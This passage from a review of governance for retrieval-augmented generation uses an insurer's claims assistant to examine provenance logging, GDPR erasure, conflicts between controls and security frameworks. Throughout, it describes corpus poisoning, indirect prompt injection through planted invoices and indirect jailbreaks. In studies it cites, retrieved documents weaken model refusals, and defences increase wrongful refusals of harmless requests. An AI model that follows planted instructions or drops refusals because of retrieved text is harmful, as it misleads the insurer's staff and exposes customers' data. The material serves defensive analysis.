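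Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026), in *ContextNest*, propose a specification for the documents side of this record. They call a system governed if it has six properties:

- Provenance: every version comes with its author and dates.
- Version identity: the versions of a document form a numbered sequence, and each log entry points to exactly one.
- Integrity: a check reveals any later change to a version's content, author, dates or position.
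- Deterministic selection: the same query on the same state of the collection always selects the same versions.
- Traceability: the log identifies exactly the versions behind each output.
- Temporal consistency: the system can reconstruct which versions were current at any recorded point in the past.

Sulpovar and colleagues argue that a standard RAG index, which they define as embeddings of passages plus a top-k search, provides none of these properties. They show for each property that the necessary part is missing. The argument works, but mostly because their definition leaves out parts such as authors and version numbers. They acknowledge that working systems can add these parts, as the claims assistant does with its manifest of approved manuals.

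Their own experiment contradicts the claim about deterministic selection if RAG includes keyword search, as it does in their comparison table. They ran 50 queries 20 times each on 1,060 documents. Keyword search returned the same documents every time. Vector search results varied for 40 queries, but the researchers had rebuilt the index in a different order every five runs and rotated between the versions. They also set the search to consider only 4 candidates, compared with pgvector's default of 40. The test shows that rebuilding an HNSW index can change its results, but it doesn't show that an unchanged index gives random ones.

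If the insurer rebuilds its index to erase Ms Keller's embedding, rerunning an old question about someone else's claim may return different passages. The log therefore has to record the passages each search returned at the time.

In another test, 30 questions had both a current and an outdated answer. ContextNest's method of selecting documents by tags got 97% right, keyword search on current documents got 90%, and keyword search that included old versions got 93%. These scores differ by only one or two questions, and including outdated documents seemingly helped, so the test provides little evidence about answer quality. The first author has a financial interest in PromptOwl, the company that owns the specification.

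ContextNest lists audit fields for the document, its version and author, and the time of access. It omits the permissions at that time, the model version, the prompt and the output, so the insurer would have to add them.

### A history that nobody can change

ContextNest protects its version history with a chain of hashes:

$$h_n=\text{SHA-256}(h_{n-1}:c_n:n:\text{editor}_n:\text{time}_n)$$

Here $c_n$ is the hash of what the system stores for version $n$. If someone changes version 3, its hash changes and no longer matches the rest of the chain. Someone who can rewrite the whole chain can still hide a change, so an outsider, such as the insurer's auditor, should hold a copy of the latest hash.

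The specification describes no way to erase a published version. Deleting the text of version 3 and keeping $c_3$ would leave the chain's links intact. However, by default, ContextNest stores full copies of only version 1 and every tenth version, and records each of the others as changes to the previous one. Without version 3, nobody could reconstruct versions 4 to 9. The insurer would have to store full copies of any document it may need to erase.

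A blockchain makes deletion even harder. In *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*, Lu, Tang and colleagues (2025) store the reliability scores of data sources on a blockchain so that no single party can alter them. This works for scores, but personal data should stay off the blockchain because nobody could remove it.

### Erasing a person from the record

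The log of an answer about Ms Keller's back may contain the same paragraphs as the report she wants erased. What remains for an auditor depends on how the insurer logs the passages:

| The log contains | What an auditor can establish before erasure | What remains after the report is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Exactly what the model read | Everything, unless the insurer also erases the log entry |
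| References to versions | The same, by looking up the versions | Which versions the answer used, but not what they said |
| Hashes of the text | Whether a given text is the one the model read | The same, if the clinic or Ms Keller still has a copy |

Logging references instead of text is the best default because the text then exists in only one place. Storing the complete prompt would create a second copy, so the insurer should store the prompt as a template plus references. It should take the same care with the output, which may repeat the diagnosis.

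A hash can still be personal data, even if it looks anonymous. There are only about 36,500 possible birth dates in a century, so a computer can hash them all and find the match almost instantly. A long medical report is much harder to guess, but anyone who has a copy can hash it and confirm that the insurer used it. Adding a secret key to the hash stops outsiders from doing this, but the insurer can still link the hash to Ms Keller as long as it has the key or stores the hash next to her claim number. The deletion certificate in *Ghost Vectors* has the same weakness, since it contains a hash made from the user's ID, the key periods and the time.

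Anonymising the records does not necessarily solve the problem either. Sun and colleagues cite a 2020 case in which the Greek regulator reprimanded the insurer Axa for anonymising customer data so that it could keep it past its expiry date or after an erasure request.

Under the GDPR, a person who wants data erased needs one of six grounds, such as that the data are no longer necessary or that they have withdrawn the consent on which the processing relied. Even then, the insurer may keep data to the extent necessary for:

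- freedom of expression and information
- a legal obligation, or a task in the public interest
- public health
- archiving in the public interest, research or statistics, if erasure would make these impossible or seriously impair them
- establishing, exercising or defending legal claims

The exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims matter most to an insurer. If Ms Keller could still sue over the payment, the insurer may need the report and the record of the answer as evidence. It does not need the report in the search index, the cache or a set of test questions. It can move one copy to a locked archive that the assistant cannot search, encrypt it with a key for that claim, and destroy the key when the exception ends. The permanent log would then contain only references, the model version and the permissions. The insurer would still have to set an end date for the log.

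Erasure requests also leave records. In 2022, the Belgian regulator reprimanded an organisation for storing too much information about these requests in its logs. A log entry may well need only a request number, the date and the decision.

Most known erasure failures are simpler than an embedding left behind after deletion. Sun and colleagues collected 205 European enforcement decisions on erasure from the GDPR's first five years. In 79 of them, organisations answered requests late or never, and in 78 they applied exceptions wrongly. Only 20 involved missing delete functions or deletions that did not reach every system, though outsiders rarely notice such faults. Regulators also fined Google and Spotify for refusing requests without a proper explanation, even though the refusals were correct. If the insurer keeps Ms Keller's report as evidence, it has to tell her so and give the reason.

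## How the requirements support and obstruct one another

Ms Keller's erasure request brings two legal duties into conflict, but many controls serve several requirements at once. The clearest case is provenance, the record of where a passage came from and who approved it. It lets the search exclude unapproved files, which about doubled the share of correct answers in Yingyan He's poisoning test. It also helps staff trace an attack. If a letter wrongly waives an excess, staff can use the log to find the passage behind it and the provenance record to find the shop that uploaded the invoice. They can then find that shop's other files and every letter that relied on them. A supervisor can use the same record to see who approved what.

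Tran and colleagues point out that methods for tracing an attack mostly diagnose it afterwards instead of preventing it. Provenance can help prevent further attacks, because it lets the insurer block the shop's login and remove its remaining files before a search returns them. Tracing also helps with leaks, because personal data in an answer may come from a retrieved document, the model's training or public information. If the model memorised the data, tighter permissions will not help.

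A smaller corpus has fewer files that could leak and takes less time to vet. If an insurer no longer needs 20,000 of the 50,000 claim files in its corpus, deleting them cuts vetting time by about 1,700 hours, at five minutes per file.

Differential privacy can limit planted documents as well as leaks. Planting a document creates two corpora that differ by one document, which is the case that the guarantee in *Private-RAG* (2025) covers. If the whole system satisfies the definition with $\delta=0$, then $c$ planted documents can raise the probability of a wrong answer only this far:

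$$\Pr[\text{wrong}\mid c\text{ planted}]\le e^{c\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{wrong}\mid\text{none planted}]$$

With $\varepsilon=1$, one planted document can raise a 1% chance of a wrong answer to at most 2.7%. With five, the limit is 148 times the original chance, which is above 100%, so the guarantee gives no protection. As with privacy, the guarantee means that the system cannot reliably answer from a single report.

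Other requirements conflict. A conflict is inherent if no system can fully meet both requirements, and it is a design conflict if a different design would remove it. The insurer's management has to decide what to give up in an inherent conflict, while its engineers can often fix a design conflict.

### Redundancy and minimisation

Voting defences need several independent passages that state the same fact, while data minimisation means keeping personal data to a minimum. The two conflict over facts about customers, such as the day a storm damaged someone's roof, but not over the policy manual, because an excess clause contains no personal data.

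There is some evidence that redundancy helps against poisoning. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) reports that the 13 attacks in the RSB benchmark, tested against 7 defences, were less effective in expanded corpora. But the benefit depends heavily on how the system uses the extra passages. Mohanty and colleagues cite a test in which PoisonedRAG still succeeded 41% of the time when the system retrieved 50 passages, although its five planted passages could make up only a tenth of the prompt. If the model had answered from each passage separately and the other 45 answers had agreed, a majority vote would have defeated the attack by 45 to 5. Adding passages to one shared prompt therefore exposes more personal data in return for limited protection.

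For example, the contractor asks when the storm damaged a customer's roof. Ten passages in the claim file give the same date, and the system takes a vote. When all $n$ passages agree, the vote tolerates the corruption of fewer than $n/2$ of them. Access control lets the contractor read only four of the ten. Because the contractor needs only the date, a minimisation rule then keeps only the most relevant of those four.

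The last column gives the chance that at least half of the passages are wrong, in which case the vote could fail. It assumes that each passage independently has a 5% chance of being wrong.

| Stage | Passages that vote | Corrupted passages tolerated | Chance that at least half are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole claim file | 10 | 4 | 0.006% |
| After the permission check | 4 | 1 | 1.4% |
| After minimisation | 1 | 0 | 5% |

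Each control works as designed, so a tester who examined them one at a time would find no fault, yet the certificate is lost. The percentages apply to accidental errors such as typing mistakes, but an attacker would target the one remaining passage.

Asking a question often can also gradually reduce the number of documents available to vote on its answer, because *Private-RAG* retires documents that have used up their privacy budget.

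The insurer can avoid much of this by voting earlier. A trusted process reads all ten passages when they arrive, takes the vote and stores the date as a separate passage for the contractor, like the "claim file complete" entry. The vote then still uses all ten passages. But the process needs a lawful reason to read them, and someone must decide whether the contractor may learn a fact that comes partly from closed documents. Attackers can also target the stored date, so it needs a hash and an approval like any other document. If the insurer later erases one of the ten sources, it has to repeat the vote.

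Where an authoritative source exists, the insurer may not need a vote. One approved copy of the policy manual is better evidence of the excess than ten letters that mention it. The inherent conflict is therefore limited to facts that appear only in personal documents and that nobody can vouch for. For those facts, more protection against false documents requires more personal data.

### Inspection and encryption

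Encryption obstructs document checks because software has to read a document to check it. An intake check cannot find white text in an invoice it cannot decrypt, and a filter cannot compare the claims in two encrypted passages.

Some encryption methods still allow searches. Distance-preserving encryption scrambles embeddings but keeps the distances between them, so the nearest passages remain the nearest. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu et al.) cites a 2025 study of this method that measured how well an attacker could rebuild the text from stolen embeddings. The rebuilt text's BLEU score, which measures overlap in wording from 0 to 100, fell from 83 to 12.

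A filter such as GuardRAG, which looks for tight clusters of embeddings, could in principle still work on scrambled embeddings, but scrambling would disable a filter that reads words. Both points are inferred from how the tools work, so an insurer would have to test them. An intruder can also use the distances that survive scrambling to see which claim files resemble each other.

The simplest remedy is for intake software to check the invoice, record the result with a hash of the text, and then encrypt the file. But if researchers discover a new kind of attack, the insurer has to decrypt its old files to check them again.

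It could do that in secure hardware, a protected part of a processor whose contents even the server's operator cannot read. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports that such hardware is still difficult to combine with vector search and that methods for searching encrypted data scale poorly. Whichever method the insurer chooses, the model normally receives readable passages and can quote them, so encryption does not replace controls on the answer.

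Encryption inherently conflicts with inspection only when it has to keep out the party doing the inspecting. For example, a clinic might encrypt a report so that only the handler can open it. The insurer's software then can't screen the report, but it can't index it for the assistant either.

### Citations and confidentiality

A citation that helps the handler can disclose too much to a reader who is not allowed to open the source. Even a title such as "Discharge letter, psychiatric clinic" reveals that someone received psychiatric care.

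Removing the quotation does not hide the source, as the output-filter test in *Protection Is Not One Event* showed.

The remedy is to separate the citation in the log from the citation on the screen. The log records the exact passage and version used for every answer, which investigators need to find the source of a leak. The screen shows only sources that the reader may open. The handler sees the page of the medical report, the repair shop sees the policy clause, and the contractor sees a reference number that claims staff can look up. That number should identify the answer, not the document, because a contractor who saw the same number under two answers would learn that both drew on the same hidden file.

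Some conflict between transparency and privacy remains under any design. If a customer disputes a refused claim and the refusal relies on a neighbour's statement, the insurer cannot show the customer all of the evidence and also fully protect the neighbour. A person has to weigh the two interests and decide what the software should disclose.

### Refusal and usefulness

Reducing missed refusals increases needless ones because the detector that flags unanswerable questions makes errors. A more accurate detector reduces both.

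Failures to refuse harmful requests and wrongful refusals of harmless ones can also increase together. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) tested DAMA, which edits a model to reduce stereotypes. On a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, DAMA raised the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse by 62% and the share of harmless requests that it wrongly refused by 16%. More frequent refusals therefore do not necessarily make a model safer. Retrieved text can also cause needless refusals, according to earlier research cited in *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026).

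A refusal can be useful without revealing whether a record exists. The assistant can follow "I found no report that you can open" with the same sentence every time: "If you need one for this job, ask the claims team."

### Checking calls and outside providers

Many of the checks in earlier sections need extra calls to a language model. If another company hosts the model, each call sends that company the question and some of the passages.

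TriShieldRAG sends the same passages to models from three companies, and a second vote brings the total to six calls. Unless the insurer hosts some of these models itself, it needs agreements with three suppliers, and medical data may end up in three sets of logs.

The panel offers little protection against false documents because its answers are not independent. The insurer can get a more useful kind of independence by having one in-house model read ten passages in ten separate calls, which sends no data to an outside recipient. A second company's model may still catch mistakes that the first one tends to make, but the insurer can test whether it does with questions that contain no personal data.

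Running everything in-house limits memory, computing power, index size and model quality, according to *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. These limits are tightest on phones and other small devices, but even a company server may have to use a weaker model than the best hosted ones. The survey also describes systems that search locally and then fill in a template, which may be enough for a payment letter with three fields.

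Extra model calls can even reduce exposure. Mohanty and colleagues describe Cordon-MAS, a system in which one model turns documents into a list of claims and another checks the claims against each other. The model that writes the answer receives only the claims that passed. If the insurer ran the first two models itself and used a hosted one only for writing, the supplier would receive "damage confirmed, excess €500" instead of Ms Keller's medical report. Cordon-MAS needs three or four calls in a row, so the handler would wait longer.

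A hosted model has to receive any data it reasons about. If only a hosted model can handle a difficult question about a medical report, an insurer must choose between getting the better answer and keeping the report in-house.

### Side effects inside the model

Conflicts can also arise in a model's training, where the insurer cannot see them. Meng and colleagues examined whether a defence against one risk changes a model's exposure to others. They applied six defences, two each for safety, fairness and privacy, to three small open models. They then tested each of the 18 defended models on six risks outside the defence's own area. The tests included whether a model followed harmful instructions, agreed with stereotypes or revealed email addresses from the Enron archive. The researchers set aside 11 comparisons with rates close to zero, which left 97.

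Their measure is the relative change in a risk:

$$\text{relative change}=\frac{\text{risk after}-\text{risk before}}{\text{risk before}}\times100\%$$

For example, a method for making a model forget private data raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.2-1B failed to refuse from 37.1% to 50.2%. The researchers tested each model five times before and after applying it, with matching prompts and random seeds, and counted a change as significant if it was larger than variation between runs could explain.

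Of the 97 comparisons, 79 showed a significant change, 42 of them harmful and 37 helpful. Chance alone would produce about five. Fairness defences had the most harmful side effects, with 22 harmful and 8 helpful, while safety defences had 9 harmful and 17 helpful. The researchers also tested 14 defended models that other teams had published. In those models, 49 of 69 comparisons showed a significant change, 41 of them harmful.

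Some significant changes were small, such as a 2.3% relative rise in agreement with stereotypes. The five runs used the same trained model, so they do not show how much the result would vary across retrainings of the defence.

It was hard to predict whether a side effect would be helpful or harmful. One safety method made the privacy judgements of Llama-3.2-1B 28% worse but those of the larger Llama-3.1-8B 9% better. The effect also depended on the type of privacy test. Another safety method reduced by 31% the share of direct requests for private information that Llama-3.2-1B failed to refuse, but made the model leak 13% more under a data-extraction attack.

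At least some of these conflicts come from the training method. For each of five harmful cases, Meng and colleagues identified 52 to 165 neurons that pushed the two risks in opposite directions. They repeated the training but kept the weights of those neurons fixed. This reversed 35% to 196% of the side effect, and the defence still met its original target. A figure above 100% means the risk fell below its starting level.

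The study covered changes to models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and excluded system-level filters, so it did not test RAG pipelines. It does not show that four out of five permission checks or citation rules have side effects. It does give the insurer a reason to repeat all its tests when a supplier releases a "safer" version of a model, including tests for risks the supplier does not mention.

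Researchers found similar effects earlier in classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) summarises these findings and provides software for measuring such interactions across eight risks. For example, adversarial training, which trains a classifier on inputs altered to fool it, makes the classifier harder to fool but can increase privacy and fairness risks. Earlier work by Duddu and colleagues identified overfitting and memorisation as the main causes of these effects. A defence that makes a model fit its training records more closely also helps an attacker find out what those records were.

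Watermarking a model and protecting privacy seem to be inherently in conflict. An owner can prove that someone stole a model if the model has memorised a set of unusual records, which serve as a watermark. Differential privacy limits how much a model can memorise about any record, so stricter privacy should weaken the watermark.

Nouyep and colleagues cite work in which combining defences reduced security. They consider the principle relevant to RAG but note that the work covered only classifiers.

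### When retrieval weakens refusals

RAG adds a conflict of its own, because the retrieved passages that the model has to rely on to answer correctly can also lead it to answer questions that its supplier trained it to refuse.

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested 11 models with and without retrieval. Eight of them gave unsafe answers more often with retrieval, although 94.7% of the retrieved documents were safe. Among answers based only on safe documents, the unsafe share rose in nine models and fell in Gemma-7B and Zephyr. Adding more documents led to more unsafe answers, which is another drawback of redundancy.

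In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) tried to separate the possible causes. They asked five open models 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, and chose the documents themselves so that search quality would not affect the results. The table shows how often each model gave the correct, and therefore potentially harmful, answer.

| Model | No documents | Documents with the answer | Documents on the topic, without the answer | Random documents |
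|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Three automatic judges also rated whether each answer was unsafe, and the majority decided. By this measure too, documents containing the answer led to the most unsafe responses. With documents that were merely on the topic, the rate of unsafe responses for Gemma, Llama and Ministral returned to roughly its original level or below. The rate was slightly above its original level for Phi-4 and clearly above it for Qwen. In one case, Qwen generated a statement that the documents lacked the information, then generated the information from its training.

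The newer test confirms that harmless documents can weaken refusals, but mainly in one of the five models. Prompt length is an unlikely cause, since random documents led to the fewest unsafe answers. The models were small, and the researchers ran the test once, without the system prompts and filters that a company would add. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* reports a related effect in AI agents that search the web. It occurred with genuine, unaltered pages, even ones that argued against what the user had asked for.

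The low rates with random documents are partly misleading. Phi-4 refused one question without documents because the request was dangerous, but with random documents it refused the same question because they did not mention the subject. The second refusal would end if someone added a document with the answer.

The insurer's fraud unit keeps files that describe in detail how customers staged burglaries and storm damage. A model that normally refuses to explain how to fake a claim may well explain it when the prompt contains such a file. If only fraud investigators can retrieve these files, the permission check also prevents unsafe answers to everyone else. But the investigators need the explanation, so a model that always refuses to give it would be useless to them.

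When the insurer compares models, it should test their refusals with its own passages in the prompt. In the test by Indira Saravanan and Fraser, Qwen ranked third of five models for safety when given no documents, but last when the documents contained the answer.

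## Frameworks that combine the requirements

The insurer now has dozens of controls to choose from, and some of them weaken others. Several frameworks are meant to help organise these controls. The most detailed ones turn a description of the system into a list of risks and countermeasures, while others provide software, a plan for organising the work, or just a score. Nobody has yet measured whether teams that use the RAG-specific frameworks end up with more trustworthy systems, so for now these frameworks are mostly useful for helping a team notice issues it might otherwise miss.

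### Eleven risks and thirteen mitigations

Ammann, Ott and colleagues (2025), in *Securing RAG*, reviewed research papers, industry reports and blog posts and condensed them into a matrix of risks and mitigations. These are the risks, with examples from the claims department:

| Code | Risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Flaws nobody knows about yet | An undiscovered bug in the vector database |
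| R1 | Ordinary limits of RAG | In a long prompt, the model overlooks the exception for old pipes |
| R2 | Leak of retrieval data | The contractor gets names from files outside the assignment |
| R3 | Embedding inversion | A thief rebuilds part of a medical report from its embeddings |
| R4 | Membership inference | A former partner learns that a psychiatric clinic's letter is in the corpus |
| R5 | Disclosure during embedding | An outside embedding service receives the whole corpus |
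| R6 | Disclosure during prompting | A hosted model receives the retrieved medical passages |
| R7 | Prompt disclosure | A handler pastes a customer's letter into a question to a hosted model |
| R8 | Knowledge corruption | An invoice falsely states that the insurer has waived the excess |
| R9 | Indirect prompt injection | An invoice tells the assistant to summarise a medical history |
| R10 | Indirect jailbreak | A planted document gets the model to explain how to fake a claim |

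The next table shows the matrix with its rows and columns swapped. A cross means that Ammann and colleagues consider the mitigation useful against the risk. R8 to R10 share a column because their marks are identical. In the column for R0 and R1, a cross applies to at least one of the two.

| Mitigation | R0, R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | R5 | R6 | R7 | R8–R10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymisation: remove personal details for good | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | |
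| Pseudonymisation: use placeholders, then restore the details in the answer | × | | × | | × | × | × | |
| Synthetic data: replace real records with artificial ones | × | × | × | × | × | × | | |
| Access limits on documents and on the service | × | × | | × | | | | × |
| Stricter system instructions | | × | | × | | | | × |
| Input validation: reject or clean harmful questions and documents | × | × | | × | | × | × | × |
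| Evaluation and monitoring | × | × | | × | | | | × |
| Self-hosted models | | | × | | × | × | × | |
| Added noise in embeddings, text or results | | × | × | × | | × | | |
| Distance threshold: drop passages too unlike the question | | × | | × | | × | | × |
| Summaries instead of full passages | | × | | × | | × | | × |
| Re-ranking: let another model filter the passages | | × | | | | × | | × |
| Minimal exposure: less data, fewer services, a simpler system | × | × | | × | × | × | | |

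The row for pseudonymisation makes sense. The insurer's software can replace "Ms Keller" with "Person 14" before sending a prompt to a hosted model, then restore her name in the answer. The supplier never sees the name, so R6 and R7 have crosses. Whoever reads the answer does see it, which is presumably why R2 has no cross.

The matrix is less useful against the planted invoice. It lists the same seven mitigations for a false statement and a hidden instruction, although reading invoices in a separate model call helps only against the instruction. Its thirteen mitigations also do not include a manifest of approved files, which worked well in Yingyan He's poisoning test.

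A cross also doesn't show how strong the protection is. Excluding R0 and R1, 66 of the 117 combinations have a cross, so the matrix narrows the choice by less than half. Re-ranking, for example, has a cross against leaks but made no significant difference in the LeakDojo experiments. Ammann and colleagues themselves write that re-ranking alone is not enough and that noise does not necessarily add much protection.

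The paper also acknowledges that some mitigations may affect performance or accuracy, but it does not address this. That is a serious omission for anyone choosing controls. The distance threshold has crosses against six of the eleven risks, more than self-hosting, yet it can greatly reduce answer quality. A team that chose its controls by counting crosses would not learn of this loss until the handlers complained.

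### Three layers of protection

Ammann and colleagues treat the matrix as the innermost of three layers. The outermost is ordinary IT security, for which they recommend existing guides such as the German IT-Grundschutz, ISO/IEC 27001 and NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The middle layer covers AI and language models in general and includes the OWASP lists and NIST's AI framework described below. Project and risk management, data governance, and model testing, deployment and monitoring apply to all three layers.

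The order is sensible, because even a perfect permission filter cannot stop someone from phoning the claims department, pretending to be a doctor and getting an untrained employee to read out the file.

A team can find the risks that matter by asking who uses the system, where it runs, where the documents come from and who can change them. R8 and R9 apply if invoices come in through a portal, and R6 and R7 apply if the model is hosted. Answering these questions takes a few minutes, and the insurer would learn of the risk from its invoice portal before a repair shop exposed it.

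The insurer should keep its hashes and second approvals even for documents that no outsider can edit. Ammann and colleagues consider R8 irrelevant if only trusted administrators can change the data, but this shortcut goes too far. An administrator can be dishonest or have a password stolen, and the insider attack that changed a tax deduction by $500 required only permission to edit.

### Selecting risks from a description of the deployment

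The security meta-model that Nouyep and colleagues published in October 2026 automates this selection. A meta-model defines what kinds of things a security model may contain and how they connect. In this one, a RAG system exposes surfaces, which enable attacks. The attacks exploit weaknesses and create risks, and each risk affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. Mitigations are linked to the risks they reduce and, if preventive, to the weaknesses they remove.

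For the false statement in the invoice, the chain runs as follows:

1. The system accepts documents from outside, so it exposes the document surface.
2. That surface enables corpus poisoning.
3. The attack exploits CWE-345, the entry for insufficient checks of authenticity in a public catalogue of software weaknesses.
4. The result is risk R8, a corrupted corpus.
5. R8 affects integrity, and the catalogue has 11 mitigations for it.

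An engineer can use the catalogue number to look the problem up in other security tools. The number is a coarse label, though, because 14 of the 16 poisoning attacks map to the same one, CWE-345.

Nouyep and colleagues filled the model with 38 attacks, 41 risks and 72 mitigations from 43 publications. A user describes a deployment through six properties, and fixed rules then remove risks or mark them as reduced or aggravated. Suppose the claims assistant uses a hosted model and keeps no conversation history:

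| Property | Claims assistant | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Type of RAG | Text only | Removes five risks specific to fact networks or to images and sound |
| Source of documents | Outsiders with a login | None |
| Network | Internal | None |
| Conversation history | Off | Removes one risk |
| Location of the model | Hosted by a supplier | Aggravates three confidentiality risks |
| Can take actions | No | None |

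That leaves 35 of the 41 risks, three of them aggravated. In the researchers' own example, an online shop's search engine, 40 remain.

Changing one answer at a time shows which answers affect the list of risks. If the insurer ran the model itself, the three aggravated risks would return to normal. If it accepted only internal documents, four poisoning risks would count as reduced. But a portal with logins gets the same result as one open to the whole internet, because only the value "internal" has a rule. Letting the assistant take actions, such as making payments, adds a new surface but leaves the list of risks unchanged, because the catalogue contains no attack on that surface.

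The catalogue has different views depending on the reader's job. The head of security sees attacks and available defences, while the data protection officer sees the risks to each kind of data and can use them in an impact assessment. Penetration testers, who look for weaknesses by attacking the system, can follow the whole chain from an entry point to a risk.

### Where the catalogue has holes

Five risks in the catalogue have no mitigation, and four of them apply to the claims assistant:

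| Risk | What it could look like at the insurer |
|---|---|
| Silver noise | Many planted passages repeat part of the right answer and crowd out the rest |
| Conflict between passages | A planted circular contradicts the policy manual |
| Soft advertising | An invoice gets the assistant to recommend one repair shop |
| Denial of service through false warnings | A planted safety notice makes the model refuse to answer |

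An empty entry means that Nouyep and colleagues found no suitable defence in their sources, but the insurer may still have one. Its system can answer questions about cover from the policy manual alone, which would exclude a planted circular, and a separate step can detect contradictions before the model writes anything.

A filled entry, on the other hand, does not mean that a defence works. The researchers accept five kinds of evidence for linking a mitigation to a risk, including logical deduction. They also warn that attackers have already bypassed several of the listed defences, and that many defences come from papers mainly about an attack.

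The model treats attacks one at a time. The planted invoice combines a false statement, an injected instruction and a leak, and the catalogue lists each of these but not the sequence. Only one of the listed risks affects availability alone. The catalogue also omits ordinary mistakes, such as a handler getting the 2023 excess from a genuine manual, because the researchers excluded papers on answer quality that did not address security.

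Nouyep and colleagues acknowledge that only one person extracted the entries and that nobody has validated the model on a system in daily use. They plan a study with practitioners. Their tool is already built, so the insurer can try it on its own deployment.

### One application and two plans

The *AI Engineering Blueprint for On-Premises Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, from April 2026, is the framework closest to something the insurer could install. It combines an architecture with a working reference application for a company's own servers. A company can start with search and answer generation, then add access control, filters for improper requests, query rewriting, answer checks and monitoring.

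The components are separate services, so the insurer could replace the bundled file storage with its own or swap the search component without changing the rest. The package does not include a language model. If the insurer also runs the models locally, no data leave the building, which addresses R5 to R7 in the matrix for outside suppliers but does not prevent a contractor from requesting too much information.

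The researchers have finished a first version of the software but have published no measurements of its accuracy, speed or resistance to attack. They plan to conduct interviews and case studies with industry partners. They also plan to add evaluation tools and components for continuous learning and better explanations, although the last two are among the ten requirements the blueprint is meant to meet. An insurer that adopts the application will know where controls belong but must test for itself whether they work.

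*AGL-1* (Sure, 2026) proposes one governance layer for all of a company's AI systems. In its example, a support assistant uses an outdated policy, calls a tool with wider permissions than its user has, and leaves logs that nobody can use to reconstruct what happened. The model may have followed its instructions perfectly, but the company had no controls around it.

The layer has seven domains, each with a minimum of evidence to keep:

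| Domain | Question for the claims assistant | Part of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Identity-aware retrieval | May this contractor read this passage for this job? | The decision and its reason |
| Policy enforcement | May the assistant put this in a letter? | Version of the rule, and any exception |
| Provenance | Where did this answer come from? | Sources, prompt, model and approvals |
| Memory | When does a stored summary expire, and who can correct it? | Owner, expiry date and corrections |
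| Knowledge integrity | Is this edition out of date or in conflict with another? | Date, authority of the source, what replaced it |
| Control of agents | What may the assistant do without approval? | Tool calls and approvals |
| Observability | Where are problems building up? | Incidents, violations and quality measures |

These records would supply most of what ContextNest leaves out of its audit log, including permissions, the prompt, the model and the handler's approval. They would also create many more copies of personal data. Sure ties the records' retention to risk and regulation but gives no procedure for erasing a customer's data on request. None of the seven failure modes behind Sure's model involves a planted document or an injected instruction.

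One independent researcher developed AGL-1 and calls it a reference model, not an empirical benchmark. It sets deadlines of 30 days for an inventory of AI systems, 60 for controls on the riskiest uses, and 90 for evidence records, but no case study supports these periods. The inventory is trivial for an insurer with one assistant but becomes valuable when each department has bought its own.

*Engineering the RAG Stack* has even less to build from. In this review of RAG designs from January 2026, Wampler, Nielson and Seddighi (2026), in *Engineering the RAG Stack*, give five levels of governance maturity:

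| Level | Governance | Monitoring | Compliance status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic | Improvised, reacts to incidents | Manual | Non-compliant |
| 2. Managed | Written procedures | Some automation | Partially compliant |
| 3. Defined | Standard processes, preventive measures | Systematic | Mostly compliant |
| 4. Measured | Quantified, with predictions | Live dashboards | Fully compliant |
| 5. Optimising | Continuous improvement | AI-driven | Exceeds compliance |

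The governance and monitoring columns can help a manager plan the next step, but the compliance column is misleading. A small firm with improvised governance can comply with the law if it has little personal data and handles it properly, while an insurer with live dashboards is in breach if it ignores Ms Keller's erasure request. Wampler and colleagues did not assess any organisation with the scale, so there is no evidence that firms at level 4 break fewer rules than firms at level 2. Their table of regulations by industry lists mostly American rules and has no row for insurance.

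### The general standards

NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) is a voluntary framework for managing the risks of any AI system. It has four functions. "Govern" assigns responsibilities across the organisation, "map" establishes what a system is for and what could go wrong, "measure" assesses those risks, and "manage" deals with them. For the claims assistant, that could mean appointing an owner, listing who can upload documents, testing for wrong excess amounts, and deciding whether the error rate is acceptable. NIST leaves the tests and thresholds to the organisation.

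Version 1.0 is still current. NIST is revising it, partly because the White House asked in July 2025 for the removal of references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. KPMG (2026) describes a draft Cyber AI Profile that would extend NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI, for use alongside the AI framework. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks and mitigations that focuses on AI agents, and it is accepting comments until 18 December. The taxonomy could give the insurer and its suppliers common names for attacks, which would help because the research literature uses words such as "protection" loosely.

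ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI. The reference page *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* calls it the certifiable complement to the NIST framework. A certificate can reassure a business customer that somebody at the insurer is responsible for the assistant and reviews its risks. It covers how the organisation manages AI, so it does not show how often the assistant quotes the wrong excess.

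The list from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) deals much more directly with software. OWASP (2026) announced the newest Top 10 for language-model applications on 2 September. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, prompt injection now ranks first and the disclosure of sensitive information second. Excessive agency is third, ahead of risks from the supply chain and the poisoning of data or models. Unbounded consumption is sixth and misinformation seventh. The last three places go to the exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and unsafe handling of the model's output.

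Excessive agency (giving a system more freedom to act than it needs) rose from sixth in the 2025 list to third, and unbounded consumption of computing resources rose from tenth to sixth. These changes make the gaps in the meta-model more important. Nouyep and colleagues checked it only against the 2025 list and rated seven of the ten categories as fully covered. The exceptions were these two and supply chain, which now ranks fourth.

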